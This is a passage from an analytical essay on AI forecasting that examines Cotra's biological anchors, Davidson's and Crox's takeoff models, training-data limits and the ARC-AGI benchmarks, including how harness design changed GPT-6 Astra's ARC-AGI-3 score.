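AI companies had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by 2022. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, according to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), and Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2022. Estimates for GPT-4 run from 2 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵, or twenty to thirty lifetimes. Later models have not always used much more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, also took about 3 × 10²⁵, and *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) guesses that GPT-5 took less than ten times as much as GPT-4.

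Whether a lifetime's computation was a good threshold depends on the definition of AGI. If GPT-4 counts as AGI, as Interconnects holds, the threshold was right to within a factor of thirty. But GPT-4 scored only 27% on the ten-ability exam. By that standard, twenty lifetimes of computation were not enough with the methods of 2023. They might be enough with better methods, since a human brain needs only one lifetime's worth, if Carlsmith's estimate is right.

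A newborn's brain already has a great deal of structure that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a neural network usually starts training from random numbers. If evolution accounts for most of the computation needed to produce human intelligence, the lifetime figure leaves most of it out.

### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra wanted to know when training a "transformative model" would become affordable, so she estimated the compute required in six ways and gave each a probability. She warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post in which she released the work, that the numbers were still "very much in flux". By a transformative model she meant one model whose many copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Later writers usually treat her dates as dates for AGI, though her definition is based on economic impact, not human-like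 breadth.

Her figures estimate what transformative AI would require with the algorithms of 2020; they don't define it. She uses that requirement as a proxy for when it will arrive. Training one enormous model is a brute-force way of building it, so Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary of her report, suggests reading her answer as a "soft upper bound" on when transformative AI will arrive.

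The lifetime anchor, the lowest of the six, is the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32. According to Epoch AI, the brain figures led Cotra to an estimate of about 10²⁷ FLOP, which she raised to 10²⁸. The raised estimate is ten thousand times the product worked out above. She raised it partly because engineers' creations tend to be less efficient than nature's. Another reason was that a low figure would make it quite likely that a model on the scale of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, could already have been transformative, which would mean that investors had been passing up an immense profit.

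The evolution anchor, the highest of Cotra's anchors, is the total computation done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors since the first neurons. Cotra assumes that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, and that their average processing power was that of a nematode worm. Her total of 10⁴¹ FLOP over 500 million years (about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ seconds) works out to about 6,000 FLOP/s per ancestor. Alexander gives this anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report gives 10⁴¹.

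People sometimes use the evolution anchor as an upper limit on the compute needed, because they think rerunning evolution would surely be enough. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that our ancestors evolved in an environment that already existed, while a computer rerunning evolution would have to simulate one. The anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP covers only the computation done by brains.

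Three more anchors estimate the cost of training a neural network that does as much processing as a brain:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. A language model processes three or four words of text in that time. Larger networks need more data points because they have more adjustable numbers, called parameters, to set.

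Cotra was least sure about the effective horizon length, her term for the number of subjective seconds per data point. It measures how much data the model must process before its trainers can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. This is about a second for a model that predicts the next word, but might be a year for one that runs a company. Cotra divided horizons into short (up to about 17 minutes), medium (up to about 12 days) and long (up to about 32 years). Each step up multiplies the estimated training compute by about 300.

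The genome anchor also uses a brain's processing power but assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Training then resembles evolution because each data point takes years.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
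| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None, because all are too low | Higher still | 10% |

### From FLOP to dates

Three trends then bring the requirement within reach:

- Computing gets cheaper. Cotra has the price of a FLOP halving every 2.5 years until it has fallen by about six orders of magnitude.
- Developers spend more. She has the most expensive training run costing $1 billion in 2025 and doubling every two years after that, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP.
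- Algorithms improve, so the same result takes less computation. She has the requirement halving every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, down to a floor.

The medium-horizon anchor shows how these combine. Cotra assumes that a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, so the $1 billion run comes to 4 × 10²⁶. By 2040 the price of compute has halved six times, a factor of 64, and spending has grown about 180 times, which makes 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP affordable. Better algorithms have cut the requirement from 3 × 10³⁴ to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, the minimum she allows for this anchor. That is still six or seven times the affordable amount, a gap that closes after three or four more years of growth.

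Someone can therefore afford the median medium-horizon model by the mid-2040s. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors, which together carry 30% of the weight, are mostly within reach by then. So is about half of the medium-horizon anchor's 30%, which brings the total probability to roughly 45%. Cotra's full calculation, which gives each anchor a wide spread, produces a similar figure of 47% by 2050. Its probability reaches 10% in 2031, 50% in 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

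She expected the model's forecasts to be too optimistic about the next few years, because obstacles such as regulation could cause delays. She thought they were too pessimistic about later decades, because researchers would probably find ways to build transformative AI other than scaling up the algorithms of 2020. By 2022 she had moved her own median estimate for its arrival to 2040.

Cotra's spending assumption looked bold at the time. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her inputs with those of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, in a 2022 tournament. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train. Cotra had overestimated by a factor of 2.5, and the superforecasters had underestimated by a factor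 of eleven.

### Davidson's model and Crox's audit

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to let AI speed up its own development. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, his central question is how long it will take to get from AI that could automate 20% of jobs to AI that could automate all of them. As AI does more of the design of chips and algorithms, both improve faster, which brings further automation sooner. The post reports that this moved the median date of AGI from 2053 to 2043.

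Davidson measures progress in effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a company uses four times as many FLOP as last year and its algorithms need a third as many for the same result, its effective compute has grown twelvefold.

By 2026 most of the forecasts Alexander followed put AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and he asked why Cotra's had come out so late. He relied on John Crox's 2025 audit of Davidson's model, which replaced the assumed growth rates with rates Epoch AI had measured. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and on the price of computing. Their largest error was on algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year when it was about 200%.

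The effect adds up over the long distance they had to cover. From GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to the middle of Cotra's range is about twelve orders of magnitude, so

years needed = 12 ÷ log₁₀(growth per year)

If training compute grows 3.6 times a year from 2020, it would reach the threshold in about 22 years, around 2042. At 10.7 times a year, it would take about 12 years, until around 2032.

The audit itself gives different numbers. In Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), effective compute grows by a factor of about 12 a year, compared with about 2.5 in Davidson's original model. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes 11 years at the faster rate and 30 at the slower. The slower rate leads to 2050, which is much closer to Cotra's own median than 2042 is. Alexander also gives 3.6 as the measured growth of physical computation alone, so one of his two uses of the number may be a mistake.

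The audit also shows that Davidson's model underestimated growth in physical training compute. On the settings Crox lists, this compute grows about twofold a year, whereas Epoch AI measured four to five times. This error was about as large as the model's underestimate of algorithmic progress. Alexander's account fits Cotra's forecast better, because she expected spending to surge up to 2025. Going from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to the 4 × 10²⁶ she expected five years later takes growth of about five times a year, close to what happened.

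She underestimated algorithmic progress, and she told her readers that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on one study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress than that, because a transformative model seemed a harder target than a benchmark. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects recent estimates for language models, which give a halving every six to eight months.

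Alexander also says that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 with the measured growth rates, which overstates their effect. In the audit, the new growth rates alone move the full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from lowering the threshold.

Davidson had put the requirement at 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Crox started from the AI of late 2024, which he put at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP and judged able to automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude. On that scale, full automation needs about 2 × 10³² FLOP, several thousand times less than Davidson's figure. The model gives 2032 with only this change and late 2028 with both changes. Crox also drew up three scenarios of his own with different assumptions about future growth. Full automation arrives in 2026 in the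 aggressive scenario, 2027 or 2028 in the central one, and 2035 in the conservative one.

Crox extrapolates his new threshold from what AI can already do, not from the brain. The threshold therefore depends on the figure of 2.5%, which he admits is hard to ground in data. He says the true share could be as low as 0.25% or as high as 15%. The threshold also depends on the six orders of magnitude, which could be one or twelve. In the aggressive scenario, AI automates every task by the end of 2026. That scenario looks certain to fail, but the other two could still happen.

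A lower threshold also matters in practice. Crox expects energy supply to become a serious obstacle at about 10²⁹ physical FLOP per training run, chip production and data at about 10³⁰, and communication within data centres at about 10³¹. A requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ is far above all of these, so it could be met only with better algorithms.

### Which anchors have failed so far

A forecast centred on 2052 cannot be shown wrong in 2026. Alexander judges Cotra's date mainly against what other forecasters now expect, and they could be wrong too. Her compute anchors allow a better test, because an AI's training compute can exceed them without the AI becoming transformative.

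Crox's figure of 10²⁷ effective FLOP for the best models of late 2024 is measured against the algorithms of 2022, while Cotra's baseline is 2020. With algorithms improving threefold a year, the same models come to about 10²⁸ effective FLOP on her baseline, which matches the lifetime anchor. Newer models have exceeded it, and no change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has followed. On these rough figures, the lifetime anchor was too low even after Cotra raised it.

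Alexander thinks the record also rules out the short-horizon anchor. He cites METR, a research group that measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, and points out that agents now handle tasks that take people hours. But Cotra's horizon is how soon feedback arrives in training, not how long a task the finished model can do. A model could learn from quick feedback and still manage long tasks. The anchor also hasn't been tested yet, because it is set at 10³² FLOP, and effective compute that started at 10²⁸ in late 2024 and grew twelvefold a year would have reached only about 10³⁰ by late 2026.

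### Did the anchors do any work?

Much of the criticism of Cotra's report concerns whether its conclusion came from facts about the brain at all. The blogger nostalgebraist called the model a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law will continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, someone can eventually afford any amount of it, however absurd. Alexander replies that this is one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth, and that given those assumptions the model is still useful for calculating a date. He also thinks AGI will come before Moore's law ends.

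Cotra's inputs partly support each of them. In the worked example, cheaper chips contribute a factor of 64 between 2025 and 2040, less than spending or algorithms do. But spending and algorithms reach her limits around the 2040s and early 2050s, while chip prices don't reach theirs until about 2075. The model's forecasts for the second half of the century therefore depend mostly on Moore's law, as nostalgebraist said.

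His more damaging criticism, made almost in passing, was that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on a single paper and spent her time on the wrong things. Alexander now agrees that this is where the model went wrong.

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research criticises how the model handles uncertainty. The model uses single fixed halving times for computing prices and for algorithms, and he argues that these should be ranges that change over time. Cotra let readers try other values, but her published forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many people now expect. Alexander accepts Hobbhahn's point and thinks that ranges might have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithmic progress. They would have helped only partly, because a range centred on 30% a year would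 still have been centred on the wrong value.

Other critics object to averaging the anchors. David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, mainly criticized its "ecumenical" approach, according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*. *Contra Alexander's half defence* argues that averaging helps when several sound methods measure the same thing with some noise, but not when the process that generates the estimates is unsound. The computation inside nematodes has no obvious bearing on how hard it is to train a neural network, so on this view, an anchor based on it casts doubt on the other anchors produced by the same method.

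Alexander answers that the extremes cancel out, and keeping only the medium-horizon anchor, for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, would barely change the result. He is right, since the weighted average of the exponents in the table is 34.8 and that anchor's exponent is 34.5. But this means the forecast depends on whether that one anchor is right, and the others add no evidence for it. *Contra Alexander's half defence* compares the defence to excusing an economist whose forecast allows for both the Second Coming and an alien arrival, on the grounds that the two cancel out.

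One commenter on Alexander's article suspects that social pressure had more or less settled Cotra's answer in advance, and that if she had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she might have adjusted something else until the date looked respectable again. Alexander doubts this, because there was hardly any other research on algorithmic progress for her to choose from. The commenter replies that when Cotra later shortened her forecast, she made about five changes, none of which was simply to speed up algorithmic progress, so she had other ways to reach an earlier date. Nobody can establish her motive, but the anchors run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, so a forecaster could get almost any date this century by changing their weights.

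Yudkowsky's more basic objection was that new kinds of algorithm would make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks no such change had happened by early 2026, but *Contra Alexander's half defence* counts reasoning models, which do much more computation while answering, as one. A commenter there replies that extra computation per answer soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace growth in training compute for long.

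### Cannell's rule

Cannell uses a simpler rule, that the capability of both brains and machines tracks the total computation that has gone into training them. His estimate therefore doesn't need horizons, genomes or worms, and a machine only has to match the total computation a brain performs over its lifetime.

GPT-4 fits the rule poorly, since its training used twenty or thirty lifetimes' worth of computation and it still could not do many things that an adult can. Cannell can answer that AGI also needs a brain-like design and upbringing, but then computation is necessary but not sufficient, and his account is partly about mechanism. His date of about 2048 for the singularity fits this combined account better than it fits the rule alone, since developers passed the lifetime total in about 2022.

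GPT-5 also fits poorly with a training compute threshold. It scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on the ten-ability exam, but if *Contra Alexander's half defence* is right, it used less than ten times as much training compute. GPT-4 used about 100 times as much as GPT-3. Something other than training compute must have contributed to GPT-5's score, such as better algorithms or longer reasoning before each answer.

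Counting effective compute instead would account for those improvements, but it makes the rule harder to test. Anyone with the right records can count physical FLOP without looking at what the model can do, whereas measuring the gain from algorithms requires comparing how well models perform. If a model turns out unexpectedly capable, a forecaster can always conclude that its algorithms were better than they seemed. Crox also warns that algorithmic gains may not simply multiply compute, because some improvements work only for one family of models or only at a certain size.

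### Computation in current forecasts

Forecasters still use computation, but fewer of them now base the threshold on biology. Davidson's model and GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, follow Cotra's method, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. *Contra Alexander's half defence* recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who praised Cotra's work, kept her framework but replaced her biological anchors with his own estimates of how much computation AGI needs.

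A commenter on Cotra's original post observed that the framework assumes very little. Someone who thinks data is the real bottleneck, for example, can enter a higher compute requirement and a slower rate of improvement. No arrival date for AGI could therefore refute the framework, only the numbers someone had entered.

The AI Futures Project treats growth in compute as one factor in how fast AI advances, but it defines the threshold as a level of performance. Alexander reports the team's guess that AI will seriously speed up its own development once it can handle tasks that take people from a few weeks to a few months. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) forecasts that growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers will slow. After adjusting for this slowdown, and assuming that progress otherwise continues at its 2025 pace, it forecasts that AI research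 will take off between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Epoch AI has dropped the threshold altogether in some of its work. Its *Epoch impact report 2025* describes a study in which Epoch extended the trends in computation, power and data to 2030. Epoch estimated how well AI would perform by then in software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction, but did not name a quantity of FLOP at which AI becomes general.

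## Data requirements and the efficiency of learning

A training compute threshold assumes that there is enough data to train on. Large language models, neural networks that learn by predicting text, need more text as they grow, and people have written a limited amount. This kind of training could therefore run out of data before it runs out of computing power.

### How much text a model needs

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three quarters of an English word. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied how best to divide a fixed budget of computation between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 models and concluded that the two should grow together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Their model Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on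 1.4 trillion tokens, outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same amount of computation.

Training takes about 6 FLOP for each parameter and each token. At 20 tokens per parameter, this gives

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

Training with a hundred times as much computation requires ten times as much text. Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, would require about 3 × 10¹⁷ tokens if text were the only data.

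The ratio of tokens to parameters that makes the best use of a training budget is not a minimum requirement for AGI or anything else. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. It accepted the extra training cost because a small model is cheaper to run.

### When the text runs out

In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after excluding poor text and allowing for several passes over the rest. If trends continued, they expected developers to be using all of it between 2026 and 2032. By the formula above, 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but Cotra's anchor would need a thousand times as much text.

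In a 2022 version of the study, the group projected that high-quality text would run out before 2026. It later pushed the date back, partly because carefully filtered web pages turned out to train models about as well as books and articles do, and partly because models can train on the same text a few times with little loss. Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, has one of the largest training sets that developers have disclosed, at 36 trillion tokens. This is about an eighth of the estimated stock, and it includes some text generated by other models.

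Such synthetic data is the obvious substitute, but training on it can make models worse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained each model on the output of the previous one. The later models stopped generating the rarer kinds of text and eventually produced nonsense. Developers can avoid much of this by keeping the human text and discarding bad synthetic examples, which is easiest in subjects where a program can check the answer. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, report that the winners of one puzzle-solving competition trained on hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples.

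Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, does not need human solutions. To train R1-Zero, the Chinese company DeepSeek gave a language model problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for getting them right. The model generated the rest of its training material. Its score on a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

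By 2026, then, the stock of text no longer set a firm limit on progress. In mathematics, programming and puzzles, developers can use computation to generate training data. This is harder for tasks whose results nobody can check quickly, such as writing a five-year plan for a company, because feedback is scarce. Cotra's long horizons were an attempt to estimate how much computation training would need in such cases.

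### What a child takes in

People become generally intelligent on far less language than large language models are trained on. According to Warstadt and colleagues (2023), a child hears fewer than 100 million words by about the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or 11 trillion words, roughly 100,000 times as many.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun reverses the comparison by counting what children see. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he supposed that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second:

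16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁷ bytes ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

LeCun compared this with a language model trained on 10¹³ tokens of about 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. The child has taken in fifty times as much data. He concludes that text alone won't lead to human-level AI, because most of what people know comes from watching and acting in the world. In later talks he cut his estimate of the optic nerves' data rate to a tenth and used a larger, more recent training set, and the two totals were about equal.

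| What is counted | Child | Language model | Who has more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 10⁸ by age 13 | 10¹³ | The model, by 100,000 times |
| Bytes, LeCun in 2024 | 10¹⁵ by age 4 | 2 × 10¹³ | The child, by 50 times |
| Bytes, LeCun's later figures | 10¹⁴ by age 4 | 10¹⁴ | Neither |

The number of bytes reaching a child's eyes overstates how much there is to learn from them. One moment's view of a kitchen is nearly identical to the next, so most of the signal repeats what the child already knows. Children who are blind from birth receive almost none of this visual data and still grow up generally intelligent. This shows that general intelligence doesn't require 10¹⁵ bytes of vision, though it doesn't show that text would be enough, since these children also hear, touch and move about. Counting the words a child hears, by contrast, understates the information available to her. When she hears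 "the cup fell", she may be looking at the cup, and the count leaves out what she learns from seeing it.

### Whether evolution counts as training

Perhaps a baby can learn from so little data because evolution had already done most of the learning, just as it may have done most of the computation.

The size of the genome limits how far this argument can go. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so recording it takes 2 bits per letter, or about 750 megabytes in total. Much of that has nothing to do with the brain. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 800 gigabytes, roughly a thousand times as much. The genome is therefore too small to pass on a large store of experience, but it could hold a good learning procedure and a few expectations about objects, faces and speech.

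A short procedure may still have taken evolution an enormous amount of trial and error to find. If engineers had to repeat that search, the data requirement would have to include it. But if they can work out the procedure by thought and experiment, or copy it from the brain, a machine might need no more data than a child does. The amount of data needed therefore depends on the learning mechanism. One method could use 300 trillion tokens, while a better one might need a hundred-thousandth as much.

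### Training on child-sized data

The BabyLM Challenge tests how well current methods can learn from roughly as much language as a child encounters. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category, much of it transcribed speech. The organisers test the model's grammar and its understanding of language. In 2023 the best entries outscored models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried presenting the easy material first, as one might with a child, but most gained little from it.

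These models learned grammar from about as many words as a person learns from, but they didn't acquire a 13-year-old's knowledge or ability to reason. They also trained on the same words many times. The organisers found in 2024 that entries that used more computation generally did better, so the entrants were partly replacing data with computation. No team that year beat the organisers' baseline models in the category that added pictures to the text.

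In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and accompanying speech from a camera that a boy wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings covered only about 1% of his waking hours. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It had learned to match words such as "ball" with images of the things they name, which is a small part of what a two-year-old can do.

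### Chollet's measure of intelligence

In *Creating Intelligence*, Overmann (2026) argues that children have the same general intelligence as adults and merely lack the training data, so intelligence should be judged by how quickly a system can pick up a new skill. On this view, a child is more intelligent than a machine that needs a thousand times as much practice to become equally good at something, though one could also say that the machine had met its data requirement.

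François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, had turned this idea into a formula in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). In simplified form,

intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill × difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Skill is how well the system ends up doing the task. Difficulty is how far the task goes beyond the examples the system practised on. Priors are what it knew at the start, and experience is what it had to be told or shown while learning. Chollet measures priors and experience by how much information they carry about the task, as a share of the information a full solution requires. The share for experience can exceed 1 if the learner misses some information and has to see it again.

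Suppose two learners take up the same unfamiliar board game. The difficulty is 0.5. Each learner starts with 0.2 of the information it needs and reaches a skill of 0.9.

- Learner A picks up the game from a few matches, which carry 0.3. It scores 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.9.
- Learner B needs thousands of matches, which carry 1.8. It scores 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.225.

They play equally well, but A is four times as intelligent on this task. If B's builders wrote most of the winning strategy into it beforehand, so that it started with 0.9 and needed only 0.1 from practice, it would score 0.45, still half of A's score. Builders can increase a system's skill with data or built-in knowledge, but both count against it when its intelligence is scored.

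On this measure, a larger training set counts against a system rather than bringing it closer to a threshold. The formula is not itself a forecast, but Chollet also held that merely enlarging the models of the time would not produce efficient learners.

The formula counts only information that is relevant to the task and new to the learner. If the task is chess, a trillion tokens of recipes and football reports add almost nothing to the learner's measured experience. A language model that reads 100,000 times as many words as a child is therefore not necessarily 100,000 times less intelligent by this measure. Nobody can calculate the exact figure, because it depends on the same uncomputable program lengths as Legg and Hutter's score.

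### The ARC tests

Chollet built a test as a practical substitute for the formula. A puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows about three pairs of small coloured grids. In each pair, a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by reflecting a shape in a red line or extracting a pattern from its background. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. It gets two attempts, and an answer counts only if every square is right.

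The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as object persistence, counting and basic geometry. The organisers keep the official test puzzles hidden so that nobody can memorise the answers. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, has made them harder twice. ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) keeps the grids but combines several rules that depend on one another. ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) instead uses small video games without instructions, so a player has to discover the aim as well as the rules.

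Charts of ARC-AGI results usually show humans at 100%, which is the share of puzzles a group can solve between them. According to Vahdati and colleagues, workers on a paid online platform solved an average of 77% of one set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. More than 400 people tried ARC-AGI-2 and averaged 60%, though panels of experts solved every puzzle.

ARC-AGI-3 scores players by how many moves they take. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of moves among those who completed it. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a score of 100% as completing every level in no more moves than the baseline. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026)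 that the average tester scored only 48% on the public games.

### How the scores rose

For five years, until 2024, AI systems stayed below 20% on ARC-AGI-1 even though language models grew enormously, so Chollet was right that size alone would not solve his puzzles. The breakthrough came from systems that do much more computation while solving each puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls their common pattern a refinement loop, in which the system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and improves it. The best models now score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

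AI systems beat the later versions faster. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with those of Vahdati and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a game.

| Test | Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle, or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | 24% | $0.20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Poetiq, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 |
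| ARC-AGI-2 | By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | Commercial model |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Fields Model, competition winner | 91.25% | Offline |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.51% | Standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness |
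| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | By December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Standard harness |

These results count against the view that the earlier failures showed a permanent limit. Vahdati and colleagues, using scores from February 2026, took the drop in scores from each version to the next as a sign of "fundamental limitations" in combining rules. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the fault lies in the architecture of neural networks and that larger networks would not fix it. They said their account predicts the persistent difficulty of ARC puzzles. They can no longer cite low scores as evidence, but they could still argue that refinement loops patch an architecture that doesn't guarantee this kind of reasoning.

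The cost per puzzle, which ARC Prize treats as part of what it measures, has also fallen. OpenAI's o3 cost about $4,500 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for under $12 per puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues caution that most of this 390-fold reduction came from running fewer attempts in parallel.

Some very small systems have also done surprisingly well with almost no data. CompressARC, with 76,000 parameters, learns from the puzzle it is solving and solves 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters, solves 45%. According to Faisal, a network of 76 million parameters trained from scratch reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 in 2026. These systems suggest that a learner can make some progress on such puzzles without training on internet text. However, none has come close to the large models, and each does only this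 kind of puzzle.

### One model, two scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of hidden games with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% on the same games with the Provider Adapter harness. The harness made the difference because a language model retains nothing between requests unless the harness passes it on. The Standard harness lets the model write notes to carry forward but discards its private reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning and summarizes the record when it grows too long.

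OpenAI had found the same problem in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out each game again on every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

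Astra's results point to memory even more clearly. In the Provider Adapter it scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score in the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol got its score in the Standard harness. In that harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, still a very large gain for two months.

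Zeng and colleagues got an even bigger effect with older models. Their harness, Schema, makes a model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and plan with it. They report 95.35% for Sol on the public games, without changing the model. The figure is generous, because Zeng and colleagues reran the games that went badly and kept the better score, and ARC Prize hasn't verified it.

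The right score to use for Astra depends on the comparison. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in it. But people remember what they were thinking one move ago, so the Provider Adapter is closer to how people play and is the better guide to whether Astra learns a new game as efficiently as a person. In that harness, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than machines, but it now says that Astra has matched and passed people on this measure.

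Astra was far less efficient with money. The 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, so the same sum would have paid for nearly 1,500 attempts. Spread over 150 games, about the number ARC Prize had planned for the whole benchmark, the run's cost would be $125 a game, about ten times what the testers were paid. The run covered only the hidden part of the benchmark, so the actual cost per game was higher. Most of the testers' pay was for their time. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a brain uses on a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

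### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system had reached AGI, and it repeated this when Astra scored almost perfectly. The benchmark's games are small, have fixed goals, and always respond to a move in the same way. Real work often has none of these features. Someone learning to run a restaurant, for example, has to cope with customers who change their minds, and may find out only after a year whether the menu was a good idea. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

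This is consistent with the foundation's definition, since "any skill" covers far more than unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize says the series measures the remaining gap between AI and AGI, but critics can fairly question whether it could ever show that the gap has closed. Although a low score can show that a gap exists, a high score shows only that this test no longer detects one.

### Whether the tests reward particular knowledge

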